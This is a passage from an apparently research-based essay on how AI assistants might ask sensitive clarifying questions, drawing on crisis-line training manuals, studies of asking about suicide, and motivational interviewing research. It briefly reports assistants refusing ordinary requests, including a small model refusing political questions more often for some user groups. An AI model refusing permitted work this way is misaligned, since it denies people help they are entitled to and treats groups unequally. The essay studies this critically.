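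### When the danger is to the asker

Someone who asks for the lethal dose of a medicine may be the person at risk, and in that case several entries in the first table don't make sense. A question that drives away a controlling partner has done some good, but a person in despair who leaves is still in danger and now has nobody to talk to. Someone who admits to thinking about suicide should get support, so "nothing" is the wrong value for an honest reply.

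A caring question may also help in itself, and crisis lines have evidence on this. If 1% of askers were in danger and being asked were worth 10 to each of them, whatever they replied, the score for asking would rise by 0.1. With the other values unchanged, asking would then beat the cautious answer even if up to about 42% of the people in danger lied, instead of 22%.

The motive to lie also differs. The controlling partner wants help that the assistant should not give him. A person in despair may want the figure and also want someone to notice, so they share some of the assistant's interests. By Sobel and Crawford's reasoning, their replies should therefore be more informative. But even someone who wants help may say "no" out of shame or fear that the police will come.

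An assistant can remove one reason to lie by deciding in advance not to give a lethal dose figure, whatever the person answers. It can give general safety information, say that it won't give the figure, and ask, "Are you thinking of suicide?" A false "no" then won't get the person the figure. The drawback is that the nurse has to look it up elsewhere.

People can disagree about how much weight to give harm to oneself. Anthropic lists consent and vulnerability among the considerations that affect how much weight a harm should have, and its example of consent is a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. Consent may decide the question for an adult planning a dangerous climb, but for someone in a suicidal crisis, consent reduces the weight of the harm while vulnerability increases it.

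*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, found that professionals and users wanted assistants to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One user, for example, had been chatting about alcohol and ageing when the assistant declined to give medical advice. The preference for questions over refusals is consistent with the model, in which asking is better than refusing even when 80% of harmful askers lie. The study doesn't show that people would also prefer a question to a cautious answer. Other experiments measured reactions to cautious answers.

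### What the model leaves out

An average can hide a group for whom asking is much worse. Suppose abuse victims make up a tenth of innocent askers, and 65% of them leave when questioned, compared with 15% of the others. Overall, 20% of innocent askers still leave, so asking scores the same as before. But for the victims, asking scores an average of only 0.22, compared with 0.7 for the cautious answer.

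Assistants may also suspect some groups more than others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models asked for clarification mostly when users had stated their identity, and attributed these requests to the identity rather than to ambiguity in the question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused political questions 1.6 times as often when the simulated user's profile suggested a conservative as when it suggested a liberal, and its refusal rates varied even more by race. If two groups have the same share of harmful askers but an assistant questions one group more, innocent people in that group bear more of the harm.

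The model also covers only a single conversation. Someone who feels accused may stay away for months, including when they most need help. If an innocent asker's loss from leaving were more than about 0.75 instead of 0.2, the cautious answer would be better than asking even with no lying. Harmful askers can also start new chats and try different reasons until one works, so l may rise over time.

Finally, in the model, a reply is useful only for telling harmful askers from innocent ones, but many replies also improve the answer whatever the asker's purpose. If the widow says she only wants the photographs, the assistant can tell her where else copies might be. If 80% of harmful askers lie, asking beats the cautious answer only when replies make the full answer more than a third better for innocent askers. A preference question can bring a similar improvement without asking anyone to justify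 themselves.

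## Crisis lines: what training teaches and what service data show

Crisis lines train volunteers to ask strangers about suicide without making them feel blamed. Distress Centre's *Crisis Line Responder Manual* (2023), which prepares volunteers for a 24-hour service in Calgary, Canada, lists "the WHY question" as a common mistake. Callers may lack the insight to answer it, and may become anxious or angry if they feel blamed for their situation. Responders learn to ask "what" and "how" questions instead, such as "what were you thinking of doing next?"

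"Why did this happen?" is a request to explain the past. The recommended question is about what comes next, so callers can answer it without defending anything they have done. Distress Centre follows Roberts' seven-stage model of crisis intervention, which focuses on "now and how" rather than "then and why".

Vera House's *Web Chat Training Tool* similarly advises volunteers who chat online with people experiencing abuse to avoid asking "why". The word can sound judgmental and accusatory in text, where the reader can't hear a kind tone. It contrasts "Why would you do that?" with "What do you think made you try it that way?", which asks for the same information but sounds warmer.

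Vera House also tells volunteers to ask no more than two questions in a row, unless they need specific details, and not to put a question in every message, because people may feel interrogated. Volunteers can instead offer a tentative reflection, such as "It sounds like you are feeling worried about how your partner will react." The person can agree, correct it or say more. An assistant could answer the phone request with "It sounds as if there's something on there you need", which lets the widow mention the photographs without justifying herself.

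Distress Centre warns against asking a second question before the caller has answered the first, since this confuses people and disrupts rapport. An assistant can easily make this mistake because it can fit five questions into one message. For example, "What do you need from the phone, does your partner know, and have you tried asking?" reads like a form, and the middle question sounds accusatory.

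When a question offends someone, Distress Centre recommends an apology, which it calls perhaps the most useful tool a responder has. According to its manual, a sincere apology will often repair the damage, though this is based on trainers' experience and has not been measured. An assistant could write, "I'm sorry, that sounded as if I doubted you." When a person goes quiet in a Distress Centre chat, the responder checks in, waits two minutes, checks in again with a warning that the chat may close, and after another two minutes sends a closing message that invites the person to return. By contrast, most assistants write only after the user has written, so someone who closes the window in anger never sees an apology.

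### Why the same manuals require direct questions

Distress Centre's responders must ask three questions on every contact: whether the person is having thoughts of suicide, whether they have had any in the past two months, and whether they have attempted suicide before. Responders ask about the past partly because someone who denies current suicidal thoughts may find it easier to admit to earlier ones. Talking about those can build enough trust for the person to disclose current thoughts too. If the answer to any question is yes or unclear, the responder consults a coordinator immediately.

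Vera House teaches a similar sequence. The volunteer asks whether the person is feeling suicidal and, if so, whether they have a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out, and when they intend to act. Each question follows a softer opening. For instance, the volunteer might say that people sometimes think about ending their lives after a breakup, then ask whether this person has.

These rules are consistent with the advice about "why". One of Vera House's examples of a bad question, "Why are you failing classes?", assumes a fault and makes the person explain it. "Are you having any thoughts of suicide?" is about what is happening to the person, who doesn't have to justify the thoughts to get help. Distress Centre responders also ask everyone this question, so it implies nothing about the individual. A caller who knows this has less reason to wonder what they said to prompt it.

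Responders may still ask for reasons once someone has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Distress Centre tells responders to listen patiently to the person's reasons for dying before discussing reasons for living, and suggests reflections that begin "right now suicide appears to be an answer because…". By then, the person has chosen to talk about it, and the responder is asking to understand the person rather than to decide whether to help.

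Distress Centre has a different rule for violence, abuse and self-harm. Responders ask about these only if they have a reason, such as a remark by the caller or a noise in the background. They then ask directly: "You mentioned violence, is this a concern?" Repeating the caller's own word makes it clear why they are asking. Responders also learn that the person describing a risk may be the one causing it.

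An assistant could use both rules. The phone request alone gives it little reason to ask, "Are you afraid of your partner?", but if the user adds that her partner always knows where she is, the assistant can refer to that. A request for the lethal dose of a medicine already concerns a danger to life, so an assistant could ask everyone who makes it about suicide and tell them, "I ask everyone who asks about this." That explanation is specific and doesn't accuse the nurse of anything, but it has to be true. The assistant would also need a plan for when someone says yes. Distress Centre, for example, gives the police a chat user's IP address if the danger is urgent and the person won't provide any information.

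Crisis lines sometimes conceal why they are asking a question. In its manual, Distress Centre suggests that if emergency services need to find a caller who won't or can't give a location, responders ask about the caller's surroundings, such as whether they can see the sunset from their balcony. It also encourages responders to practise noticing such clues in lower-risk calls. These questions may save a life, but a caller who later realised their purpose could reasonably feel deceived, and might be more guarded the next time someone asked about their surroundings.

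### The "always ask" policy

Crisis Text Line, a US service that offers counselling by text message, did not at first encourage its counsellors to ask about suicide, for fear of suggesting it. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, said in a 2020 radio interview, Tri States Public Radio's *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message*, that the service looked at its data and concluded that asking neither harmed people nor suggested suicide to them. In early 2019 it adopted an "always ask" policy, with the goal of asking in every conversation.

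Lublin said that the best time to ask was between messages 8 and 20, earlier than the service had expected. Its counsellors first express care and then ask very directly, without using the word "suicide": "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" or "Are you thinking about death or dying?" Distress Centre uses the word, and lists as a myth the belief that saying it gives people the idea. Both services want a question that nobody can misunderstand, but Lublin gave no figures comparing the two wordings.

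Texters' satisfaction rose from 85% in early 2019 to 87% at the end of the year. Lublin attributed some of the increase to the policy and said that people feel "seen" when counsellors ask. That may be right, but there was no control group, and better training, new counsellors or a different mix of texters could also explain a rise of two percentage points. The figures are better evidence that the policy didn't make texters much less satisfied than that it made them more satisfied.

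Satisfaction ratings can also miss the people most upset by a question. At Distress Centre, responders transfer callers to a satisfaction survey only if their risk is moderate or low and they don't call frequently. The survey therefore leaves out the callers in the greatest danger and anyone who hangs up when asked about suicide. However, responders must report every contact that ends before they have asked all three questions, and explain why. A count of those reports would be a better measure of trusting behaviour than a satisfaction score.

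*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of services that people can use without a referral or a long wait. One of the studies gives a rare example of a question driving people away. Many users of Suicide.ca, a Canadian prevention platform, dropped out when the initial questionnaire asked for personal information. That question was not about suicide, and people who want to stay anonymous have an obvious reason to avoid it. The review also found that people who called or texted crisis services were consistently less distressed or suicidal by the end, but most of the studies had no comparison group, and the improvement can't be credited to any single question.

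The timing that Lublin recommended is hard for an assistant to copy. A counsellor who asks at message 8 has already exchanged several messages with the texter, while someone who asks an assistant about a lethal dose may send only one. The assistant can still express care before asking its question, but it has to do so in its first reply, before the person has any reason to believe that the care is sincere.

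### What made concern feel genuine

An expression of care helps only if the person believes it. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* describes an analysis, presented in 2024, of more than 57,000 conversations. Researchers used machine learning to find features of counsellors' messages that predicted whether texters felt the counsellor was genuinely concerned. Texters who felt this were 10 times as likely to find the conversation helpful, and five times as likely to say they were less suicidal by the end.

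Ratings were higher when counsellors matched the texter's message length, speed, formality and emotional intensity. They were also higher when counsellors used more positive language, provided they varied it. Ratings were lower when counsellors often wrote "I" or "me", and when they relied heavily on templates, the prepared wording that helps them respond under pressure.

The templates may not have caused the lower ratings. Counsellors probably use them more when a conversation is going badly or the risk is high, and those texters might have given low ratings anyway. A texter who is at ease may also write long messages and draw long replies, so matching could be a result of a good conversation as well as a cause. The 10-fold and five-fold figures are also limited because texters rated both the counsellor's concern and their own improvement, and someone who feels better may judge everything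 more kindly. Crisis Text Line warns that a statistically significant pattern may be too small to matter clinically, and says it still needs to check whether the patterns differ between demographic groups.

Some of the findings also conflict with Vera House's training. Its list of tentative openings includes "I get the feeling that you…" and "I hear you saying that…", which use the pronoun associated with lower ratings at Crisis Text Line. The training also encourages longer messages as a sign of care, whereas Crisis Text Line advises brief replies to brief texters. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the wording could show which advice is better.

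The result about templates is a reason for an assistant to be wary of attaching the same paragraph of sympathy and the same phone number to every mention of death. The evidence is weak, because these texters knew they were writing to a person, and repeated wording may suggest inattention when it comes from a person but not from a machine.

### Whether the question itself does harm

Many professionals share the fear that once held Crisis Text Line back. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% of whom said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients because it might encourage suicidal thoughts. In another survey, a third of 103 English general practitioners believed such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

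Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. In one, researchers gave 1,172 high-school students a questionnaire that included questions about suicide and gave another 1,170 a version without those questions. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were less distressed than the others. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, suicidal feelings rose in 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell in 17.5%.

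Later meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm from the assessment itself. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but wanted more randomised trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

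The largest of these analyses, by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, covered 13,192 people in 20 samples. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* summarises its results:

| Outcome | Comparison | Samples | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Before and after | 10 | 5,562 | No increase; a small decrease after interviews |
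| Distress | With a control group | 6 | 3,430 | No increase |
| Suicidal thoughts | Before and after | 4 | 3,699 | A small decrease |
| Suicidal thoughts | With a control group | 7 | 7,398 | No effect |
| Suicide attempts | With a control group | 4 | 5,261 | Fewer people reported an attempt |

The evidence that asking does no harm on average is much better than the evidence that it helps. People often join a study when they feel bad and improve with time, which could explain the decrease in suicidal thoughts from before to after. That benefit disappeared when there was a control group. The result for attempts is more encouraging, but it may not be due to the question. Blades and colleagues included information and discussions about suicide as well as questions, and some of the studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed also gave people telephone counselling or a school prevention programme.

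Ethics committees had approved all the studies in Blades and colleagues' analysis, and The Mental Elf points out that research without such safeguards might have different results. Participants had agreed to take part, and researchers had usually planned what to do if someone was in danger. An assistant that asked about suicide, received a yes and then replied with a stock refusal would be doing something none of these studies tested.

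An average effect near zero can also hide the fact that some people feel worse. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked 82 people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt to answer questions on their phones four times a day for three weeks. Their average mood ratings did not change, and 69% called the experience positive. But 22% said afterwards that it had worsened their mood, and 18% that it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects. The researchers had urged participants to contact them at once if the study was affecting them badly, and nobody did. An AI assistant's developer who took a lack of complaints as proof that a question was harmless could therefore be wrong.

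Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had received about 300 such prompts over roughly seven months after leaving psychiatric hospital. Some said the prompts had occasionally set off or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said the prompts had led to suicidal actions. Being asked once is a much smaller burden, but an assistant that asked whenever a person sounded sad could end up asking a daily user a similar number of questions.

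People can also object to a question that does them no measurable harm. In interviews for *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a study in two regions of India, a minority of women considered questions about suicide unacceptable or thought they could cause distress around childbirth. Others thought it was important to ask these questions.

### Questions that invite a "no"

Even a harmless question is of little use if it encourages a false answer. Distress Centre warns new responders about leading questions, because a responder who is afraid of a yes may steer the caller towards a no. Responders should consider whose needs the question serves.

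Experienced doctors do this too. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017), McCabe, Sterno and colleagues screened recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient visits in the UK and found 83 occasions when a psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts. Every opening question was closed. In 62 cases (75%), the wording favoured a no, as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" The other 21 questions favoured a yes, as in "Do you become suicidal?"

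| Wording | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient told a story instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured a no (62 questions) | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Favoured a yes (21 questions) | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

The questions that favoured a yes produced almost equal numbers of yeses and noes, so patients were not simply agreeing with the doctor. After a no, the psychiatrist moved on to another topic, so the wording of one question could determine whether the patient got a full risk assessment.

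Psychiatrists may have used negative wording mainly with patients who seemed safe, which would also produce more noes. McCabe and colleagues found that patients with more suicidal thoughts were no more likely to get a positively worded question. This counts against that explanation, but they acknowledge that the choice of wording may still have reflected the doctor's intuition. The sample was small, and 91% of the patients the psychiatrists asked had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

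In a question, "any", "ever" and "at all" favour a no, while "some" favours a yes. McCabe and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who asked about "some other concerns" learned of more problems than those who asked about "any other concerns". All three of Distress Centre's own questions contain "any", so by this standard they lean slightly towards a no, although much less than "You're not suicidal, are you?" Crisis Text Line's "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" does not contain "any".

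About a quarter of the patients didn't say yes or no. One woman, who was crying, said that she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist eventually returned to the subject with "I need to ask you", and asked whether she had ever actually had suicidal thoughts. She replied that she didn't really know. The psychiatrist then suggested that she had never consciously done anything to harm herself, and when she said no, turned to other symptoms. McCabe and colleagues suggest that such patients face a dilemma because saying no may deprive them of care, while saying yes may lead to intrusive questions or put custody of their children at risk.

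Some evidence supports letting people tell their own story. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025), a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials with 3,262 participants, linked therapy to fewer suicide attempts when it included a narrative assessment, in which patients tell their story, but not when it didn't. The two groups of therapies may have differed in other ways, and a short chat is different from a course of therapy. Still, an assistant that asks about suicide and gets the reply "I'm just so tired of everything" should respond to that before pressing for a yes or no.

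An assistant can make the same mistake when someone asks about a lethal dose. Asking "You're not planning to take this yourself, are you?" makes it easy for a person in despair to say no.

### Responders who don't ask

*Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* (Heinz, Mergl and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2012 survey of counsellors on Germany's main crisis line. The 893 who chose to respond made up 10.5% of the line's counsellors. Of these, 26% said they never asked concrete questions about suicide, or asked only if the caller mentioned it first. Most of the others said they asked if they became suspicious or if the signs grew stronger during the call, and only one said they asked in every call.

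Counsellors on the German line who wait for the caller to raise suicide may be following its principles rather than avoiding the subject, since the line is committed to non-directive listening and doesn't require a standard risk assessment. Confidence also seems to matter. Among counsellors who considered themselves very well informed about suicide, 16% waited for the caller to mention it, compared with 33% of those who felt less well informed.

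The fear that asking about suicide will do harm also persists outside crisis lines. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one participant said they didn't ask because they didn't want to trigger anything negative in the patient and would blame themselves if they did.

Waiting for people to bring up suicide themselves would be risky for an assistant. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes language-based models that judged from people's written answers how much support they needed. The simpler model was already highly accurate, but it seemed to miss suicidality in particular, and adding an explicit question about suicide significantly improved the results. Part of that improvement may come from the study's design, because the therapists who provided the benchmark ratings judged each person's need for support immediately after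 rating self-harm and suicidality. But people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks, which leaves an assistant very little to infer them from.

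## Motivational interviewing: what coded sessions show about questions

Vera House advises its volunteers to put reflections between their questions. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people ambivalent about a change such as drinking less, has a similar rule, and researchers have tested parts of it by coding recorded sessions.

*Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, a US government manual for counsellors, treats mixed feelings about change as normal. People may know that drinking harms them and still want to drink. If a counsellor argues for stopping, the client tends to argue for carrying on, so the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons to stop. The counsellor gently steers the conversation towards a goal, such as quitting smoking, and pays more attention to remarks that favour it.

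### Four skills and a trap

The manual teaches open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question, such as "What is it that brings you here today?", invites clients to tell their story, while a closed one, such as "How long ago did you have your last drink?", gets a short answer.

An affirmation recognises a strength or an effort, as in "You took a big step in coming here today." The manual recommends "you" over "I" in affirmations, because "I am proud of you" is partly about the counsellor. At Crisis Text Line, counsellors who often wrote "I" or "me" received lower ratings, which is consistent with this advice.

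A simple reflection rephrases what the client said. If a client complains that his wife is nagging him about his drinking, the counsellor can say, "Your wife is pressuring you about your drinking." A complex reflection adds a guess about what the client means but hasn't said. If a parent wants to give up marijuana because the smoke could worsen a daughter's asthma, the counsellor might say, "You want to protect your daughter." A summary brings together several things the client has said, and the counsellor then asks whether anything is missing.

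Counsellors who need information can fall into what the manual calls the question-and-answer trap, where they ask one closed question after another and the client gives short replies. The counsellor takes on the role of the expert, the client becomes passive, and the conversation can feel like an interrogation. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* (Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of weak technique from telephone coaching for heart patients. A coach asked why stopping smoking was so important, and the patient said, "my health". The coach repeated this and suggested that it was especially the heart. The patient only said yes. The coach's reply was something like a reflection, but it added little and gave the patient nothing to talk about.

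To avoid the trap, the manual recommends following each open question with two or more reflections. Supervisors can check the balance with the scoring system in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015). Lyssn's *MITI Metrics Guide* gives the system's benchmarks as one reflection per question for a fair score and two for a good one. But the system counts only one question per turn, however many the counsellor asks. An assistant that wrote one reflection and four questions in a single message would get a fair score of 1:1, even though the person would have four questions to answer.

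The manual cites research in which more reflections per question predicted better results for clients. The smoking study can add little to this, because its tables give the ratio and a urine test result for only 21 patients, far too few to support a rule. Three of the five whose coaches reached 2:1 were not smoking a year after the trial began, compared with seven of the 14 whose coaches were between 1:1 and 2:1 and neither of the two whose coaches fell below 1:1.

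Counsellors also ask permission before they advise. For example, a counsellor who knows something about a client's risk of problem drinking might first ask whether the client would like to hear it. Under Moyers and colleagues' rules, permission can last for several minutes, and a client who asks for advice has already given it. The widow has asked about the phone, so an assistant can tell her about Apple's procedure without asking permission. It makes more sense to ask before raising something the person didn't mention: "Some people who ask this are being tracked or threatened. Would you like some information about that?" A yes would hint at abuse, but the person wouldn't have to describe it.

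In the smoking sessions, information worked well when patients had agreed to hear it, openly or by implication, and the coach gave it in small amounts. The coaches' most common mistake was not asking patients afterwards what they thought of it.

### Counting what comes next

Change talk is anything a client says in favour of changing, such as "I'll miss less time at work if I cut down." Sustain talk favours staying the same, as in "Getting high helps me feel energized." Researchers count both because they seem to predict what clients do later. The review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes 54 recorded conversations with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. The adolescents rarely said they didn't want to change or couldn't, but those who did were much less likely to be abstinent one and three months later.

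In sequential coding, coders divide a transcript into single statements and label each one, using a system such as the one in Martin, Moyers and colleagues' *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*. Software then finds every counsellor statement of one kind and records the label of the client's next statement. If counsellors make 599 reflections about cutting down and clients answer 223 of them with change talk, the probability of change talk after such a reflection is 223 ÷ 599, or 0.37. An odds ratio compares the odds of change talk after one kind of statement with the odds after all the others, and a value of 1 means the odds are equal.

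Coders also record whether a question or reflection points towards change or away from it. One coach pointed towards change by asking a patient what else had improved, besides his sense of smell, since he stopped smoking. An example of a question that points away from change is "What do you enjoy about smoking?"

### Direction and form

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 coded sessions with 14 Dutch patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after they stopped taking their medication. After questions about not taking medication, the probability of sustain talk was 0.58 and the probability of change talk was 0.08. The smoking study covered 109 sessions with 24 patients. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens,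 de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 coded sessions but only four clients, who were in treatment for alcohol or cannabis use.

The table shows how often change talk and sustain talk came next. The remaining replies were neutral.

| Counsellor's statement | Medication | Smoking | Alcohol or cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question towards change | 69% change, 4% sustain | 66% change, 5% sustain | 52% change, 5% sustain |
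| Reflection towards change | 74% change, 2% sustain | 76% change, 5% sustain | 37% change, 2% sustain |
| Question away from change | 8% change, 58% sustain | 12% change, 58% sustain | 15% change, 46% sustain |
| Reflection away from change | 5% change, 67% sustain | 16% change, 58% sustain | 7% change, 31% sustain |

Whether the interviewer pointed towards or away from change made much more difference than whether they used a question or a reflection. Change talk was 37 to 61 percentage points more common after questions that pointed towards change than after questions that pointed away from it. Questions and reflections that pointed the same way never differed by more than 15 points. When both pointed towards change, reflections drew slightly more change talk than questions in the first two studies and less in the third. Reflections about carrying on smoking drew exactly as much sustain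 talk as questions about it.

The rule "reflect, never ask" therefore goes beyond this evidence. William Miller, who wrote the method's main textbook with Stephen Rollnick, does lean towards it. His handout *OARS in Motivational Interviewing* advises counsellors to offer a guess as a statement, because questions are more likely to make people defensive. That may be true, but the handout gives no data, and the three studies counted talk about change, not defensiveness. In Moyers and colleagues' scoring system, direction also matters in itself. Counsellors who dwell on the obstacles to change get a low score for doing so, even if they use open questions and reflections.

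Even the small lead that reflections had in two of the studies may have another cause. A counsellor can usually reflect a wish to quit only after the client has expressed one, whereas a question can introduce the subject. Clients who have just given one reason to quit may be about to give another, whatever the counsellor says next. Agreement can also count as change talk. In Gosens and colleagues' study, one client's "Yes" counted after the therapist said that the client wanted to stop smoking cannabis completely. The analyses also pooled all clients' statements within each study, so talkative clients had more influence on the results. In addition, a single coach led 72 of the 109 smoking sessions.

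The effect of direction also has a simple explanation. People tend to answer the question they hear, but their answers aren't necessarily sincere. In the medication study, Dobber and colleagues dismissed some change talk as artificial because the therapist had prompted it with leading questions such as "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Many users, including some controlling partners, would probably also say yes if an assistant asked, "Are you trying to recover some photographs?"

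Gosens and colleagues looked separately at other statements that the method recommends, such as affirming, offering support, asking permission and stressing that the decision is the client's. Change talk was no more likely after these than after other statements (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.40), though the odds of sustain talk were about half as high. The category left out questions and reflections, so this result doesn't count against the whole method. Earlier research on brief conversations about alcohol found more change talk after "consistent" statements, but had counted questions and reflections among them. When some of the same researchers later removed these, the link disappeared.

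### Talk about change and trust

Change talk is a poor measure of trust. In the smoking sessions, it followed 37% of the statements that the method discourages, such as confrontations, warnings and advice without permission, but only 19% of affirmations, offers of support and similar statements. Patients probably tend to answer praise with a thank-you and a warning about smoking by agreeing that smoking is bad, which counts as change talk whether or not they trust the counselor.

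The researchers in the smoking study assessed trust indirectly. Coders rated how deeply patients explored their own thoughts and feelings, and Dobber and colleagues took a score above 4 out of 7 as a sign of a trusting relationship. The score is closer to a measure of trusting behaviour than of reported trust. All the patients scored above 4, so the study can't show what kind of question loses someone's trust. The coding also had no label for feeling accused.

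One study includes a good example of a probing question that caused no offence. A woman who had stopped smoking three months earlier told her coach that she was doing fine. The coach remembered that she had previously said things were going *very* well, and asked her to be more precise about how they were going now. She admitted that she had taken an occasional puff. The coach had pursued a subject she would rather have avoided, but this was their seventh session, and she had agreed to coaching about smoking. Clients in the other two studies were likewise in treatment for the behaviour they were asked about, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a phone hasn't agreed to discuss their marriage.

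### Turning a purpose question into a reflection

A reflection begins with a guess about what the client means. The government manual gives the example of a client who says, "I drink because I am lonely." The client may have lost a spouse or find it hard to make friends. The counsellor chooses the likeliest meaning from the rest of the conversation, says it aloud, and lets the client correct it. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Resnicow and McMaster (2012) compare this to testing a hypothesis. They think even a wrong guess can be useful, because people clarify their thoughts as they correct it. They advise counsellors to hold back their questions, which may follow the counsellor's interests rather than what the client needs to explore.

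Instead of asking "What do you need from the phone?", an assistant could write, "It sounds as if there's something on the phone that you can't get any other way." The carer might reply that he doesn't need anything on the phone, but the bank keeps sending security codes to it. The assistant could then tell him how to ask the bank for his own access. A victim of abuse could write "sort of" without explaining further.

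The assistant has to keep its guess vague because it has read only one line, whereas a counsellor may have listened for an hour. A wrong guess about a death or a violent partner could hurt. The guess must also not imply wrongdoing. "It sounds as if you don't trust your partner" is phrased as a reflection, but nothing in the coded sessions suggests that it would offend less than "Don't you trust your partner?" Librarians' neutral questions, which assume nothing about the answer, may well be safer than such a reflection.

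In writing, the difference between a reflection and a question can be very slight. Miller tells counsellors to lower their voice at the end of a reflection, which an assistant can't do in text. Moyers and colleagues classify "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a reflection, but the same sentence beginning "Are you having" as a question. A reflection followed by "Is that right?" counts as both. An assistant might still add "Is that right?" because it makes it easier for people to disagree if the assistant has misunderstood them.

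A reflection doesn't solve the problem of false reasons. The controlling partner can agree that he needs something, which gives the assistant even less information than an invented story would. A reflection is therefore more useful for improving a cautious answer than for deciding who should get the full one. If the assistant starts a message with the reflection and then describes the lawful routes, people can correct or ignore the reflection and still get some help.

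Replacing a question about suicide with a reflection would be riskier. Someone who asks about a lethal dose and reads "It sounds as if you've had enough" can agree without revealing whether they are thinking of killing themselves. The reflection may encourage them to keep talking, but the assistant would still have to ask about suicide.

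## Interviews and surveys: why people stop disclosing

Many people who are having suicidal thoughts say no when asked about them directly. Joseph Obegi, a clinical psychologist, reviewed 22 studies of such denials and found that half of patients with suicidal thoughts deny them (*Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, Psychiatric News, 2021). In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide at some point in their lives. The proportion who had ever hidden this from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

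### Fear of what a yes will set off

Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist what made it hard to be honest. Unprompted, 56 of them (52%) said they feared being forced into a psychiatric hospital. Others feared unwanted medication, or that their family or colleagues would find out. In all, 78 (73%) named at least one such practical consequence. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), a journal article on 66 such clients, reports 70%, but it appears to draw on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

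Blanchard also gave 60 of the clients a list of reasons and let them tick as many as they liked. He compared their choices with those of 612 clients who had been dishonest with a therapist about something else. Shame or embarrassment was about equally common in both groups, at 62% and 61%. But 73% of those hiding suicidal thoughts ticked practical consequences, against 14% of the others. Clients seem to feel shame about almost anything they hide from a therapist, but fear of what the therapist will do seems much more specific to suicidal thoughts.

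The reason that appears most common depends partly on how researchers ask. Only 16% of Blanchard's clients mentioned shame in their own words, although 62% ticked it on the list. In Peterkin and colleagues' survey, the most common kind of reason was "negative internal experiences", at 35.6%. Blanchard's sample included nobody who had chosen to tell their therapist, so it can't show whether people who disclose are less afraid of hospital or speak despite being equally afraid.

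Some clients thought a therapist would have them committed for any mention of suicide. Others had been in hospital before and knew the rules, but didn't know how a particular therapist would apply them. One wondered whether "immediate risk" meant a week, a month or a year. Nine of the 56 who feared hospital also said they were at low risk of suicide, so some people stay silent out of fear even though they would probably never have been sent there.

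Another 18 clients (17%) kept quiet about suicide to control what they talked about. They had come for help with something else, such as anxiety, and expected the therapist to discuss little but suicide once they mentioned it. Users of an assistant could reasonably have the same worry. If someone mentions in passing that they sometimes wish they were dead, and the assistant answers every later message with a crisis number, they may learn not to mention it again.

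In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of people who had talked to a GP about suicide, participants had similar fears about losing control over who would find out. One left the surgery afraid that the doctor would ring an ambulance or tell her parents. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had thought about suicide and had seen a mental health professional. 39% had never told the professional about their suicidal thoughts. The most common reason, which the full study reports for 133 respondents, was concern that the professional wouldn't keep the information confidential.

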